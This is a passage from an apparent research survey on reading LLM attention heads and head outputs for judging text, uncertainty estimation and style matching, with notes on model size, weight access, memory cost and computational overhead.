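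- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced a model's ratings to 17 heads for CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, and 25 for STS-B, which tests whether sentences have similar meanings. These heads help the model to rate sentences when asked. They might not react to a clumsy sentence that the model is writing itself.

Head outputs may be more useful than attention weights for judging broader qualities. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) selects heads that suit a given criterion, averages their outputs over a few examples, and inserts those averages while the model judges a response. The score is the probability that the model then answers "Yes". This method can in principle work for any criterion, but it requires a separate judging step and doesn't use a simple attention statistic.

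The evidence on style is mixed. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that help a model write like a particular user, and strengthens their influence. With Llama 3 8B, the method matched users' own headlines and tweets best, but only by small margins. On scholarly titles it was the worst of the four methods compared, with a word-overlap score of 0.324 against 0.401 for the best.

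### Model size and access to the weights

Most of the tests use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. RAUQ was tested on models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, where it again had the best average result, and HeadEntropy on models as large as Qwen3 32B. The companies that offer closed models could run such tests themselves, but outsiders can't, because the companies normally return only text and sometimes token probabilities.

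Even with an open-weight model, the attention weights may not be readily available. Fast attention code processes the text in blocks and never stores the full attention matrix. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weights for 10,000 tokens would take up about 100 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than the 80-gigabyte processor on which Vazhentsev and colleagues measured RAUQ's running time can hold.

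Researchers have several ways to get attention weights when the fast attention code doesn't return them. Li and colleagues replaced that code in the last layer with eager attention, a slower version that returns the weights. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) ran the same text through the model a second time with eager attention. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) kept a separate copy of the model during training just to compute attention weights. Memory is less of a problem if the software discards the weights as soon as it has computed the statistic. Ostmeier and colleagues, for example, need to keep only one number per head.

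The amount of extra computation also depends on the statistic. Attention entropy requires all of a token's attention weights, while previous-token weight requires only one. That weight depends on a single dot product and the softmax denominator, which fast code has to compute anyway. Modified software could therefore return the previous-token weight of one chosen head with almost no extra computation. RAUQ's measured overhead of 0.3% is consistent with this, but Vazhentsev and colleagues processed one prompt at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many at once.
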